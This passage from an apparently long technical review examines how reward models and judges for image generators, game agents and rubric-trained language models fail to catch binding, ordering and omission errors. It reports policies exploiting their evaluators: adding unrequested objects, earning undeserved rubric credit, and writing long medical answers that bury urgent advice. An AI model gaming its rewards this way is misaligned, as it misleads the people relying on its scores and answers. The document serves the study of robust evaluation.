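The gains are large and carry over to new prompts. But the tests use the same reward as training, so scores would rise whether the generator learned to bind attributes or just to produce images that BLIP-VQA tends to score highly. Gupta and colleagues also show sample images, and some look like real repairs, such as a ball that becomes black as requested. In another example, the original model had left out the horse that should have been black, which is a missing object rather than a binding error.

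LOOP does not penalise the generator for moving away from the base model. Without such a penalty, policy gradient tends to favour the more common of two equally rewarded outcomes, so any images with swapped attributes that BLIP-VQA accepts could become more common during training. Checking whether they did would require inspecting the images or scoring them with an unrelated model.

### Training on preference, detector and judge rewards

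Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro for about 3,000 steps with each of several rewards and tracked how other scores changed. When the reward was HPS, the model of human preference, the HPS and aesthetic scores rose, but the scores from an object detector and from a multimodal judge of prompt matching clearly fell. Hong and colleagues describe this as a loss of compositional correctness and semantic consistency. They plot only the first 1,200 steps of the HPS run because its scores began to collapse soon afterwards.

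Conversely, training on the detector or the multimodal judge raised those two scores and lowered the scores for preference and image quality. No run used VQAScore as a reward, and it did not rise consistently in any of them.

The drop under HPS doesn't measure binding, because a detector that looks for the requested objects can accept a blue cube and a red sphere when the prompt asked for a red cube and a blue sphere. The drop also doesn't appear on every test. On WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require world knowledge, GPT-4o graded the images. Training on HPS raised the consistency score of the 1-billion-parameter Janus-Pro from 0.24 to 0.30, but slightly lowered that of the 7-billion-parameter version, from 0.43 to 0.42.

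Under every reward, the trained models drew warped, duplicated and merged objects, including a human body with a bear's head. The merged objects come closest to binding errors, since a feature of one object ends up on another. Hong and colleagues show examples of merged objects but don't count them, so we can't tell how much more common they became.

The full results for the 202 pairs of clean and distorted images described earlier help explain why training didn't remove these faults.

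| Reward | Clean image scores higher | Tie | Distorted image scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| Multimodal judge | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 |

HPS does little better than chance. The detector and the multimodal judge rarely score the distorted image higher, but they usually don't score it lower either.

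The last row is the remedy that Hong and colleagues propose. ArtifactReward asks Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts, and the score is

ArtifactReward = P("no") / (P("yes") + P("no"))

An automatic procedure repeatedly rewrote the question based on the mistakes it led to and kept the versions that worked best, without retraining the model. It used only about 200 labelled images, so the advantage could be smaller for kinds of distortion that those images don't include.

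Adding ArtifactReward to HPS raised the small model's realism score on WISE from 0.45 to 0.58. Its consistency score barely changed (0.296 to 0.300), and its aesthetic score fell from 0.61 to 0.55, partly because the colours became less saturated. With the detector as the main reward, realism rose from 0.41 to 0.56 and consistency from 0.29 to 0.32.

The 202 pairs differ in distortion, not in which object has which colour, so they give ArtifactReward no basis for penalizing a cleanly drawn blue cube and red sphere. The same procedure could be tried on pairs that differ only in which object has which colour. It would work only if the underlying model can distinguish the two images, because a better question can't give the model an ability it lacks.

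### Extra objects that satisfy a checklist

More recent work combines a preference reward with a faithfulness reward. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained two current generators, FLUX.2-dev and Ideogram-4, on 10,000 prompts from real users. For the preference reward, a model trained on about 5 million votes predicts which image people would choose. Each prompt also has a list of questions about the content it requests, and the faithfulness reward is the share that a multimodal judge answers "yes".

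Together, these two rewards sometimes led the generator to add objects that made a required concept easier to recognize. One prompt was for children's toys visible only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. The trained model drew the steam and also put a solid wooden toy horse on the table.

This resembles the hedging described earlier. An evaluator asked whether toys are visible gives a clearer "yes" when shown a wooden horse than when shown a wisp of steam. But the toy horse is a single example, from a prompt about material and visibility, so it makes hedging with colours more plausible without demonstrating it.

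Ban and colleagues added a third reward, which measures the share of questions about unwanted additions that the image passes. They apply it only to prompts that call for strict adherence. When they applied it to every prompt, the generator also removed background detail that users would have welcomed.

They then looked through 205 cases in which the trained model lost to the original, and found two recurring exploits. The model added garbled text that nobody had requested, and it made images photorealistic when the prompt asked for another style. For each exploit they built a detector that acts as a veto on the preference reward. If z is an image's normalized preference reward and v is 1 when a detector fires and 0 otherwise, the reward becomes

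z − v·max(z, 0)

If a detector fires, an image with z = 1.2 drops to 0, while one with z = −0.5 stays at −0.5. Passing the detectors adds no reward. The model trained this way won 63% of comparisons against the original, compared with 53% when a pass was treated as an extra reward. A detector for swapped attributes could serve as a veto in the same way, but none of the detectors in this study tested for swaps, and the results don't include a separate score for binding.

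### Gains under a second judge

Ban and colleagues checked whether their gains held under different judges by having Gemini 3.5 Flash, and then GPT-5.4, compare images from the trained and untrained FLUX.2-dev. The table shows how often the trained model won after training with their own preference model (first two columns) and with PickScore (last two).

| Training reward | Gemini | GPT-5.4 | Gemini, PickScore | GPT-5.4, PickScore |
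|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 51% | 42% | 46% | 52% |
| Faithfulness only | 37% | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| Preference and faithfulness | 59% | 56% | 58% | 54% |
| Both, with the reward against additions | 64% | 56% | 58% | 61% |
| Final model | 66% | 57% | 63% | 62% |

The judges agree that combining the rewards works better than using either alone, and that training on faithfulness alone makes images worse overall, even though it rewards exactly what the prompt requests.

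Gemini and GPT-5.4 disagree about the reward against additions. With the Arena preference model, this reward raised the win rate by 5 points according to Gemini and by less than 1 according to GPT-5.4. With PickScore, it raised the win rate by 7 points according to GPT-5.4 and by almost nothing according to Gemini. Each figure comes from the best of five checkpoints in a single training run, so differences of a few points are not reliable.

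Human votes support the overall improvement. In blind comparisons on the Arena leaderboard, the final FLUX.2-dev model scored 69 points above the original, well outside the margins of error of 13 and 14 points. Ideogram-4 gained about 20 points. Voters chose the image they liked better, so better general appearance could account for much of these gains.

*Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* reports results that bear more directly on attributes. In its method, a multimodal critic finds an error in an image and writes a longer prompt that corrects it. A generator that learns from the whole prompt also picks up scenery that the critic added, so the method uses two copies of the critic's description, one with the requested detail and one with what the image shows. For an image with three monkeys instead of four, the copies differ only in the number.

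If v(p) is the generator's prediction for prompt p during the removal of noise, training moves it towards

v(original prompt) + λw·[v(corrected description) − v(observed description)]

where λ sets the strength of the correction and w gives it more weight early in generation, when the layout forms. The scenery is in both descriptions and largely cancels. For a swapped image, the copies could differ only in which object is red, which would target the pairing directly.

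The second judge, InternVL3.5, matters here because the critic and the main judge are both Qwen3-VL models.

| Generator | Qwen3-VL judge, before and after | InternVL3.5 judge, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 33.9 → 45.3 | 50.4 → 59.2 |
| SD3.5-M | 19.6 → 30.7 | 35.4 → 47.9 |
| FLUX.2-klein | 23.5 → 25.4 | 40.9 → 43.9 |

All three gains also appear under the second judge, and success on the original GenEval, which uses a detector, rose too. For Qwen-Image-2512, accuracy on attribute questions rose from 74.6% to 89.8%. These results are the best evidence in these studies that training can produce gains in attribute accuracy that don't depend on one model's judgement. But a swapped colour counts the same as any other wrong colour in the attribute questions, so the result includes binding but doesn't isolate it.

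In one test in the same paper, the critic had instructions to add sunset light to every description. An earlier method that doesn't cancel the scenery raised the share of images with a sunset from under 3% to over 80%. Qwen-Image-2512's alignment score still rose from 31.8 to 37.6, because the checklist had no question about unrequested lighting.

### Agents trained on similarity rewards

Agents in virtual worlds can also learn from image-text similarity. The evaluator compares the agent's actions with an instruction and rewards the agent when the two match. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the danger with the instructions "take the red pill" and "take the blue pill", which share most of their words but lead to very different outcomes.

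Researchers tested CLIP and a similar model for video on altered pairs of behaviour and instruction. Some instructions were negated, some recordings ran backwards, and others had two subtasks in the wrong order or left one out. The models still gave many of these pairs high similarity scores. The reordered subtasks are most like a swapped caption, because every part is present but in the wrong order. None of the tests swapped attributes between objects, so the pill example is only an illustration.

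Agents trained on these similarity rewards did badly in three games. In Minigrid, where an agent has to visit a series of objects in order, they scored 12 and 19, while agents with no extra reward scored 25 and agents with a bonus for exploring new situations scored 56. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents collected similarity rewards even for falling off cliffs.

Huang and colleagues compared the two kinds of error by giving some agents accurate rewards with some removed, and others all the accurate rewards plus a small bonus of 0.1 in some of the wrong places. The false bonuses slowed learning more than the missing rewards did. These errors differ in size as well as direction, so the experiment can't establish that false positives are always worse. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that games with very rare rewards may exaggerate the effect. In Minigrid, the evaluator often missed real successes,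 probably because the game's abstract shapes look unlike CLIP's training images.

Their remedy gives a single reward, and only when the similarity passes a high threshold. It then subtracts an amount that grows with how often the evaluator has recently registered success on that instruction. For one type of agent, this raised the Minigrid score from 12 to 38 but lowered the score in Crafter, a survival game, from 9.4 to 8.0. The threshold alone gave scores of 31 in Minigrid and 10.7 in Crafter.

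In an earlier experiment with more encouraging results, Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023, *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*) used rewards from CLIP to train agents to find, lift and move objects in a simulated house and to open apps on an Android phone. CLIP overestimated success throughout, but the true reward rose along with the CLIP reward and never fell while the CLIP reward was rising, at least within the training budget. Larger CLIP models gave more accurate rewards and better agents.

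The different result may come from how Baumli and colleagues calculated the reward. If s(goal) is the similarity between the current image and the goal, then

p(goal) = exp(s(goal)/τ) / Σ exp(s(other)/τ)

where the sum runs over a fixed list of possible goals, including the right one, and τ controls how sharply the formula favours the best match. The agent gets a reward of 1 if p exceeds a threshold, and the episode then ends. An agent therefore can't collect the same false reward repeatedly, and a goal has to beat the alternatives.

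This comparison affects binding errors only if the list includes swapped goals. Suppose the list includes both "put the red cube by the blue sphere" and the same instruction with the colours exchanged, and CLIP scores them equally. Neither can have a p above 0.5, so with a threshold of 0.5 or more the agent gets no reward for either outcome. This replaces false positives with false negatives, which are safer but teach the agent nothing. Baumli and colleagues drew their alternatives at random from the task list and didn't measure binding.

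Current robotics work uses a much better judge with an adjustable threshold. In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B on real robot-arm recordings labeled as successes or failures. The judge counts an attempt as successful if its probability of "yes" exceeds α, so a higher α makes it more conservative. It filters attempts simulated by a video model, and the robot's policy learns only from those that pass.

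One task is to stack one coloured block on another, with the colours chosen from red, green, blue and yellow. The judge has to check which colour is on top, so a swapped stack is a natural test of binding. Success across the tasks rose by 39.2 percentage points, including 11.6 from the simulated attempts, but these figures don't show how often the robot stacked the right blocks in the wrong order.

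Raising the threshold α would reduce such errors only if they score lower than real successes. If the judge gives a "yes" probability of 0.9 both to red on blue and to blue on red, it accepts both or rejects both at any α. Guo and colleagues' judge has an advantage over CLIP here because its training included the robot's own failures, which may include wrongly stacked blocks.

### How many swaps the scores leave room for

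None of these experiments measured swapped pairings separately before and after optimization. The attribute scores still set an upper limit on how common swaps were, because a swapped image should fail an accurate check of each object's attribute. Beam search raised Infinity's success on colour attribution from 55% to 74%, so if GenEval judged the images correctly, the maximum share with swapped colours fell from 45% to 26%.

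Swaps could have become more or less common within that limit. If 10% of the images had swapped colours before the search, the share could have risen to 26% or fallen to zero. The score alone would prove a decrease only if the final failure rate were below the original rate of swaps, which nobody measured. For Qwen-Image-2512, failures on attribute questions fell from 25.4% to 10.2%, so swaps became rarer if they had originally caused more than 10.2% of the answers to fail.

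We can reasonably conclude that optimizing against attribute checks usually makes attributes more accurate, and that generators exploit faults their evaluators don't detect, such as warped objects, needless additions and unrequested sunsets. By analogy, if an evaluator doesn't check which attribute belongs to which object, we should expect images with swapped attributes to become more common when the generator produces them easily. This prediction is well supported, but we have not yet seen it confirmed in the experiments.

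## Text judges that check facts and criteria one at a time

Many evaluators of long texts split the text into small statements, check each one separately and add up the results, much as question-based image rewards do with a prompt. A text can then pass every check even though it combines the facts wrongly.

A judge that checks facts and criteria one at a time can accept a fact that is true of a different person or thing, pass a two-part criterion when only one part is present, or let a text make up for missing an important criterion by meeting easy ones. Only the first fault involves overlooking a binding error in the strict sense. Researchers have tried to fix these faults by grouping the checks, but the grouping serves a different purpose in each case.

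### Two people with the same name

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*, proposed splitting a biography into atomic facts, short sentences that each state one piece of information. The score of a text is the share of its atomic facts that a knowledge source, such as Wikipedia, supports:

FActScore = (1/|A|) Σ_a [C supports a]

Here A is the list of atomic facts, |A| is the number of facts, and C is the knowledge source. As in the earlier formulas, a bracket counts as 1 when the statement inside it is true. Partial credit is useful because one sentence often mixes true and false information. The early 2023 version of ChatGPT scored 58% when people checked its biographies by hand.

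FActScore's definition assumes that pieces of information in the source do not conflict or overlap. This assumption fails on Wikipedia whenever two people share a name. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, asked Llama-2-13b-chat for a biography of Dick Hanley. The model described two men of that name as one, combining the birth year of a swimmer (1936) with the death year of an American football figure (1970). The biography's FActScore is 100% because Wikipedia supports each of its atomic facts.

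A shortened version with three facts shows how this happens.

| Atomic fact | On the swimmer's page | On the football figure's page | On either page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dick Hanley was a swimmer | Yes | No | Yes |
| Dick Hanley was born in 1936 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Dick Hanley died in 1970 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Score | 2/3 | 1/3 | 3/3 |

FActScore uses the last column. The reader ends up believing in one man who combines features of two, much as people or models may report a yellow X after seeing a green X and a yellow triangle. The sentence "Dick Hanley died in 1970" no longer identifies which Dick Hanley it describes, just as "Is anything red?" no longer mentions the cube, so even a perfect fact-checker would accept it.

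Chiang and Lee's alternative, D-FActScore, restores that information in four steps.

1. Split the text into atomic facts.
2. Group the facts that a reader with no outside knowledge would take to be about the same person.
3. For each group, find the person on Wikipedia who fits it best.
4. Check every fact in the group against that person's page only.

If A_i is group i and C_i is the page chosen for it, then

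D-FActScore = (1/|A|) Σ_i Σ_{a in A_i} [C_i supports a]

The three facts about Dick Hanley form one group, and the swimmer's page fits it best, so the score is 2/3.

To measure how often models merge people, Chiang and Lee collected 500 names shared by several people on Wikipedia, 4.6 per name on average. For each name, a model wrote a biography from five Wikipedia passages. The passages kept their page titles, such as "Dick Hanley (Swimmer)", so the model had enough information to tell the people apart. Annotators checked 100 biographies from each of three models.

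| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People the text seems to describe | People whose facts it uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |

FActScore ranks Llama above Tulu, and D-FActScore reverses the order. Llama tended to copy sentences from the passages, which makes each fact accurate but doesn't distinguish between the people described. Tulu copied less and distinguished between them better. Nobody had trained these models against FActScore, but the comparison suggests that such training would encourage copying sentences without checking whose page they come from, since this is easier than checking and earns a higher score.

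Comparing the two scores is more informative than using either alone, because an invented fact lowers both, while a fact borrowed from a namesake lowers only D-FActScore. Treisman and Schmidt made roughly the same distinction for shapes when they separated conjunction errors from feature errors. The separation is imperfect because a true fact about a person may appear only on another page. Min and colleagues found that Wikipedia mentions one journalist's job on the newspaper's page but not on the journalist's own.

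Human annotation is expensive, so Chiang and Lee also had GPT-3.5 group the facts and ChatGPT check them. This automatic version ranked the models in the same order but gave smaller differences between FActScore and D-FActScore: 9 points instead of 16 for Llama, and 2 instead of 6 for ChatGPT. It probably missed many of the merged facts. A developer using D-FActScore as a reward would need something like this automatic version.

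The figures show that the score can't detect when a model merges people. They don't show how often current models do this in ordinary use, because all the models tested are now obsolete and the names were chosen to provoke errors. D-FActScore is also still an average, so a biography with 19 facts about the right person and one about a namesake scores 95%, even if the borrowed fact is a criminal conviction.

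### True events in a false order

A text can tie each fact to the right person and still be false. Chiang and Lee give the example of a sentence claiming that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true, but one doesn't explain the other, and neither of their scores measures this kind of error.

*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a benchmark of misleading stories made by reordering true events. In the paper's example, Mike was violent, he and Amy broke up, and Amy then went out with John. The false version puts the outing first, so that it seems to have provoked the violence and the blame shifts to Amy.

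The benchmark has 1,303 items based on summaries of television episodes and books. GPT-4o-mini split each correct summary into events, a program shuffled them, and GPT-4o-mini wrote a new story by adding one event at a time in the shuffled order. The share of event pairs whose order is reversed ranges from 80–90% in the easiest new stories to 5–15% in the hardest. People checked 200 of the new stories and found that, at each difficulty level, 96–100% differed in meaning from the original and 98–100% kept its events intact.

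Each judge scored the true and false summaries against the full source text. The table gives the AUROC for telling true summaries from false ones, where guessing scores 50%.

| Judge | Easiest lies | Hardest lies | Average of four levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, whole text | 69% | 59% | 64% |
| Qwen3-32B, whole text | 66% | 59% | 63% |
| AlignScore, sentence by sentence | 57% | 56% | 57% |
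| FActScore with GPT-4o-mini | 51% | 50% | 50% |
| DoveScore with GPT-4o-mini | 69% | 58% | 65% |

The same model does clearly better when it reads the whole text than when it checks atomic facts. The judges in this test were small even for 2025, and the best models of late 2026 would probably do much better when reading the whole text. But a better model would not help FActScore, because the true and false versions contain the same facts and the score discards their order before the model checks them.

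Zheng and colleagues designed DoveScore to put the order back. It separates events from descriptive facts, such as someone's profession, and combines three scores:

DoveScore = α·S_event·S_order + (1 − α)·S_descriptive

S_event and S_descriptive are the shares of events and descriptive facts that are correct, and α is the share of facts that are events. S_order is 1 minus the share of event pairs in the wrong order. In Amy's story, the text wrongly puts the outing before both the violence and the breakup, so two of the three pairs are reversed and S_order is 1/3. If the text also has one correct descriptive fact, α is 3/4 and the score is 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 = 0.5, while its FActScore is 1.

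DoveScore was only about 1 point better on average than asking the same model about the whole text. One reason is that it weights every pair of events equally, although the one pair that a lie reverses may change who is to blame. In the hardest lies, S_order would be 0.85 to 0.95 even if the judge made no mistakes, and errors in checking the facts can easily hide such a small drop.

Putting events in the wrong order is closer to getting a spatial relation wrong than to a binding error. Mike is still the violent one and Amy still goes out with John, but the relation between the events is wrong. Grouping facts by person would not expose the error.

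### Rubrics as training rewards

Judges that check one thing at a time also provide rewards for reinforcement learning. A rubric is a list of criteria for a particular prompt, each with a weight. For a medical question, one criterion might be that the answer tells the user to call an ambulance. A judge model decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that it meets:

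R = Σ w_k g_k / Σ w_k

where w_k is the weight of criterion k and g_k is 1 if the judge says the answer meets it and 0 otherwise.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way on medical and science questions. Some runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which took no part in training, graded the same answers with the same rubrics to check whether the rewards were deserved.

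Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that all three panel members reject:

exploitation rate = (weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects) / (weight of all new credits)

| Training judge | Agreement with panel, medicine and science | Exploitation rate, medicine | Exploitation rate, science |
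|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% and 76% | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% and 92% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

According to the panel, about two-thirds of the new credit was undeserved by the end of training with the weak judge in medicine. The rate also rose by about 25 points in the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of the model, so the problem isn't confined to small policies.

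Increasing exploitation of the judge explains the rising rate better than random mistakes do. Random mistakes could also raise the rate, because the policy has fewer real improvements left to make late in training, so the same number of mistakes would make up a larger share of new credit. But the training reward kept rising after the panel's score had levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions with physician-written rubrics, the model trained with the weak judge also improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then slipped to 0.277. The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.316.

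The rates for the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, are harder to interpret. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges with human experts on other answers, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as well as the panel did, so some of the credit that the panel rejected may have been deserved.

### A two-part criterion passed on one part

Mahmoud and colleagues then examined all 53,447 wrongly credited criteria. GPT-5.4 described why the training judge made each error, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into types.

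| What the judge did | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Accepted one required element when the criterion asked for two | 32.9% |
| Accepted fewer items than the criterion asked for | 3.1% |
| Inferred a claim that the answer never made | 17.9% |
| Accepted a claim without its required reason or qualification | 16.6% |
| Accepted a related but different concept | 8.3% |
| Accepted an answer on the right topic without checking the exact claim | 21.1% |

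The weak judge made about seven times as many such mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same. The judges were already instructed to pass a criterion only if the answer met every part of it, so repeating the instruction is unlikely to help much.

The 32.9% is a rate of omissions, not of binding errors. If a criterion asks for a recommendation and an explanation, and the answer has only the recommendation, nothing is wrongly paired. A criterion can also test pairing, for example by requiring 200 mg of drug A and 50 mg of drug B. If the answer swaps the doses, it still contains both drugs and both doses, but the patient gets the wrong amount of each. None of the six types isolates this mistake, so the study doesn't show how often judges miss it.

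One repair for omissions is to check the parts of a criterion separately and multiply the results, so that the criterion passes only if every part does. As with questions about images, each check still has to keep an attribute together with the thing it describes. The check "gives 200 mg as the dose of drug A" does this, but separate checks for "mentions drug A" and "mentions 200 mg" can both pass when the text gives 200 mg as the dose of a different drug.

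Separate checks also help only if the judge notices when something is missing. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) had GPT-5.5 edit 1,000 answers to delete everything that a particular criterion required, leaving only general statements. GPT-4o-mini still credited the criterion in 82.0% of the cases in which it had credited the original answer, and GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8%. When the edit instead removed general statements and kept the required content, the rates were 93.1% and 95.0%. For GPT-4o-mini, deleting the required content lowered the rate by only 11 points more than deleting general statements did.

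In one of their examples, the criterion says that the model should ask where a patient lives. The answer notes that guidelines vary by region but never asks, and the judge awards the credit anyway. Fan and Yoon call this vacuous credit. To prevent it, the judge gives each criterion three scores, for whether the answer satisfies the criterion, whether it contains the required content, and whether the evidence supports it. The credit is the lowest of the three:

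credit = min(satisfaction, coverage, support)

Their full method raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, by 6 to 20 points over training with a fixed judge. It also adds altered prompts, a second reward and regular changes to the rubric, so the gain can't be attributed to the minimum alone.

### Easy criteria that make up for a missed one

Adding up verdicts can reward a bad answer even if every verdict is correct. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) gives the example of a user who writes only "My baby has a fever". After training on a weighted sum of verdicts, the model replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both criteria that physicians had written for the case, one of which was that the advice to seek care not be buried in a long text.

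The study trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and measured it on two scales. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each question, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0, so a developer who looked only at coverage would have concluded that the model had improved.

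The paper attributes this to differences in how hard the criteria are to satisfy. In a weighted sum, making criterion i more likely to pass raises the expected reward at the rate w_i / Σ w, however hard the criterion is. A policy may therefore get the same reward for reminding the user to drink fluids as for correctly deciding whether a case is urgent. The reminder is much easier to produce, so a policy that maximizes the reward will add many such reminders before it learns to make the decision. This fits the general pattern of exploitation in which the wrong output is easier to produce than the right one.

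The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups, called dimensions, that follow the phases of a medical consultation. If q_i is 1 when the answer complies with criterion i, then dimension k has the score and weight

S_k = Π q_i and W_k = Σ |w_i|, over the criteria i in dimension k

and the reward is

R_joint = Σ W_k S_k / Σ W_k

A dimension counts only if the answer complies with all its criteria. Let p_i be the probability of complying with criterion i. If the criteria are independent, the expected value of S_k is the product of their probabilities. Differentiating with respect to p_i removes p_i from the product and leaves

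∂E[R_joint]/∂p_i = (W_k / Σ W) · Π p_j, over the other criteria j in dimension k

Meeting a criterion now raises the expected score in proportion to the probability that the other criteria in its dimension are all met. For example, a dimension might have half the total weight and three equally weighted criteria.

| Criterion | Chance of complying | Rate of gain, weighted sum | Rate of gain, joint scoring |
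|---|---|---|---|
| Decides correctly whether the case is urgent | 0.1 | 0.167 | 0.405 |
| Reminds the user to drink fluids | 0.9 | 0.167 | 0.045 |
| Lists symptoms to watch for | 0.9 | 0.167 | 0.045 |

Under joint scoring, improving the decision raises the reward nine times as much as improving the reminder. But joint scoring has a drawback when a dimension contains two hard criteria. If each has a 0.1 chance of passing, the same formula gives a gain of only 0.045 for improving either one, because the other will probably fail anyway. The policy may then rarely receive a reward for being half right.

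ProRubric also gives each dimension a failure clause, which names something that voids that dimension, such as delaying urgent care. The paper compared the full method with several alternatives, averaging results over three training runs for each trained model.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
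| Weighted sum, critical criteria count three times as much | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single dimension | 36.9 | 33.5 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from 1 to 10 | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Requiring the same criteria to hold jointly recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, and ProRubric recovered 10.8. Shorter answers and heavier weights on the critical criteria made little difference. This is good evidence that how the verdicts are combined matters, at least in medicine. In science, grouping the criteria in their original wording recovered little, and they had to be rewritten as well.

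It is weaker evidence for strict joint scoring, because one overall score for the whole checklist did as well as ProRubric, and so did partial credit. Neither alternative gives any criterion a fixed reward on its own. The version with one dimension also shows the drawback of strict scoring. In about two-thirds of its groups of sampled answers, every answer received the same reward, which provides no learning signal for GRPO, the training method used in the study.

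ProRubric has a language model rewrite each group of criteria as one paragraph, so the judge gives one verdict per group and there are no separate verdicts to multiply. This turns many simple criteria into a few compound ones, and judges often accept a compound criterion when an answer meets only one part. In a test before training, deleting the key recommendation from an answer lowered the reward by only 2.2 points out of 100 under ProRubric, compared with 0.9 under the weighted sum. This hints at the problem, because a strict judge should have removed credit for the whole dimension unless the answer was already failing it.

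### Missing criteria or a bad sum

Mahmoud and colleagues had earlier found a similar reversal and explained it differently. After a model was trained with the strong judge in medicine, the panel of three models preferred its answers to the original model's on 86% of prompts when using the rubrics. Without the rubrics, the panel preferred the original model's answers on 78%. It rated the trained model's answers as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the reversal to what the rubrics leave out, since 90.2% of their weight is for including something and only 8.6% is for avoiding errors or unwanted content.

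Only part of that 90.2% consists of presence checks in the sense used here. About 21% of the weight goes to criteria that ask for a topic or a list of items. Another 49% goes to criteria that require a specific claim, such as that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy. If a response swapped the two quantities, the claim would be false, and a careful judge would reject it.

An additional experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* suggests that both explanations are partly right. It added one criterion to every rubric, requiring the response to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the user. This raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2 under the weighted sum and from 36.8 to 43.1 under ProRubric. Filling this gap in the rubric helped about as much as grouping the original criteria, and doing both helped more than either alone. The added criterion is almost the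 same as what the appropriateness test measures, so the gain may somewhat overstate its benefit.

No version matched the untrained model's 54.1 for appropriateness. A mild KL penalty of 0.01 gave the closest useful compromise. With it, ProRubric scored 48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for coverage, while the weighted sum scored 27.9 and 27.7. A stronger penalty brought both methods close to the untrained model but left little of the gain in coverage.

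These scores all come from a judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which agrees with physicians slightly less than physicians agree with each other. A second judge, GPT-5.6-luna, gave lower scores in the same pattern: 34 for the untrained model, 14 for the weighted sum and 20 for ProRubric.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tried a remedy that needs no grouping. In their medical run with Qwen3-8B, the training judge's score climbed to 72%, while a stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and then declined. They removed a random 30% or 50% of the criteria from the reward at each training step so that the policy couldn't rely on any one criterion. Late in training, removing about half raised the stronger judge's score from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. The decline shrank but did not stop, which makes sense because the reward, averaged over many steps,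 still favours the same answers as the full weighted sum.

### What each kind of grouping repairs

D-FActScore and ProRubric both group checks, but D-FActScore changes which evidence can support a fact, while ProRubric changes how the verdicts combine. The table applies each idea to three simple texts, assuming every individual check is accurate. The two parts of the compound criterion count as separate checks.

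| Text | Average of separate checks | All checks must pass | Average, with facts tied to one person | Tied to one person, and all must pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged biography of Dick Hanley, three facts | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| One part of a two-part criterion missing | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Nine easy criteria met, the decisive one missed | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

Joint scoring alone gives the merged biography full marks because Wikipedia supports each of its facts. Checking that the facts all belong to one person exposes the binding error, but nine easy criteria can still outweigh the decisive one.

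With both repairs, all three texts score zero, but so would a long biography with a single wrong date. A policy would learn little from a reward that strict. It seems more sensible to form small sets of facts that depend on each other, such as a drug and its dose, give a set credit only if all its facts pass, and average across the sets.

*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) introduces GEAR, a method that records which criteria depend on others and reduces the credit for a criterion when its prerequisites are probably unmet. In the paper's experiments, GEAR did better than both a flat sum and a hard rule that removes all credit when a prerequisite fails. However, like the linked questions in Davidsonian Scene Graph, these dependencies can't restore a pairing that the individual checks have dropped. If "Dick Hanley was a swimmer" is the prerequisite for "Dick Hanley died in 1970",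 each statement still passes if a page about any Dick Hanley supports it, even if the two pages describe different people.
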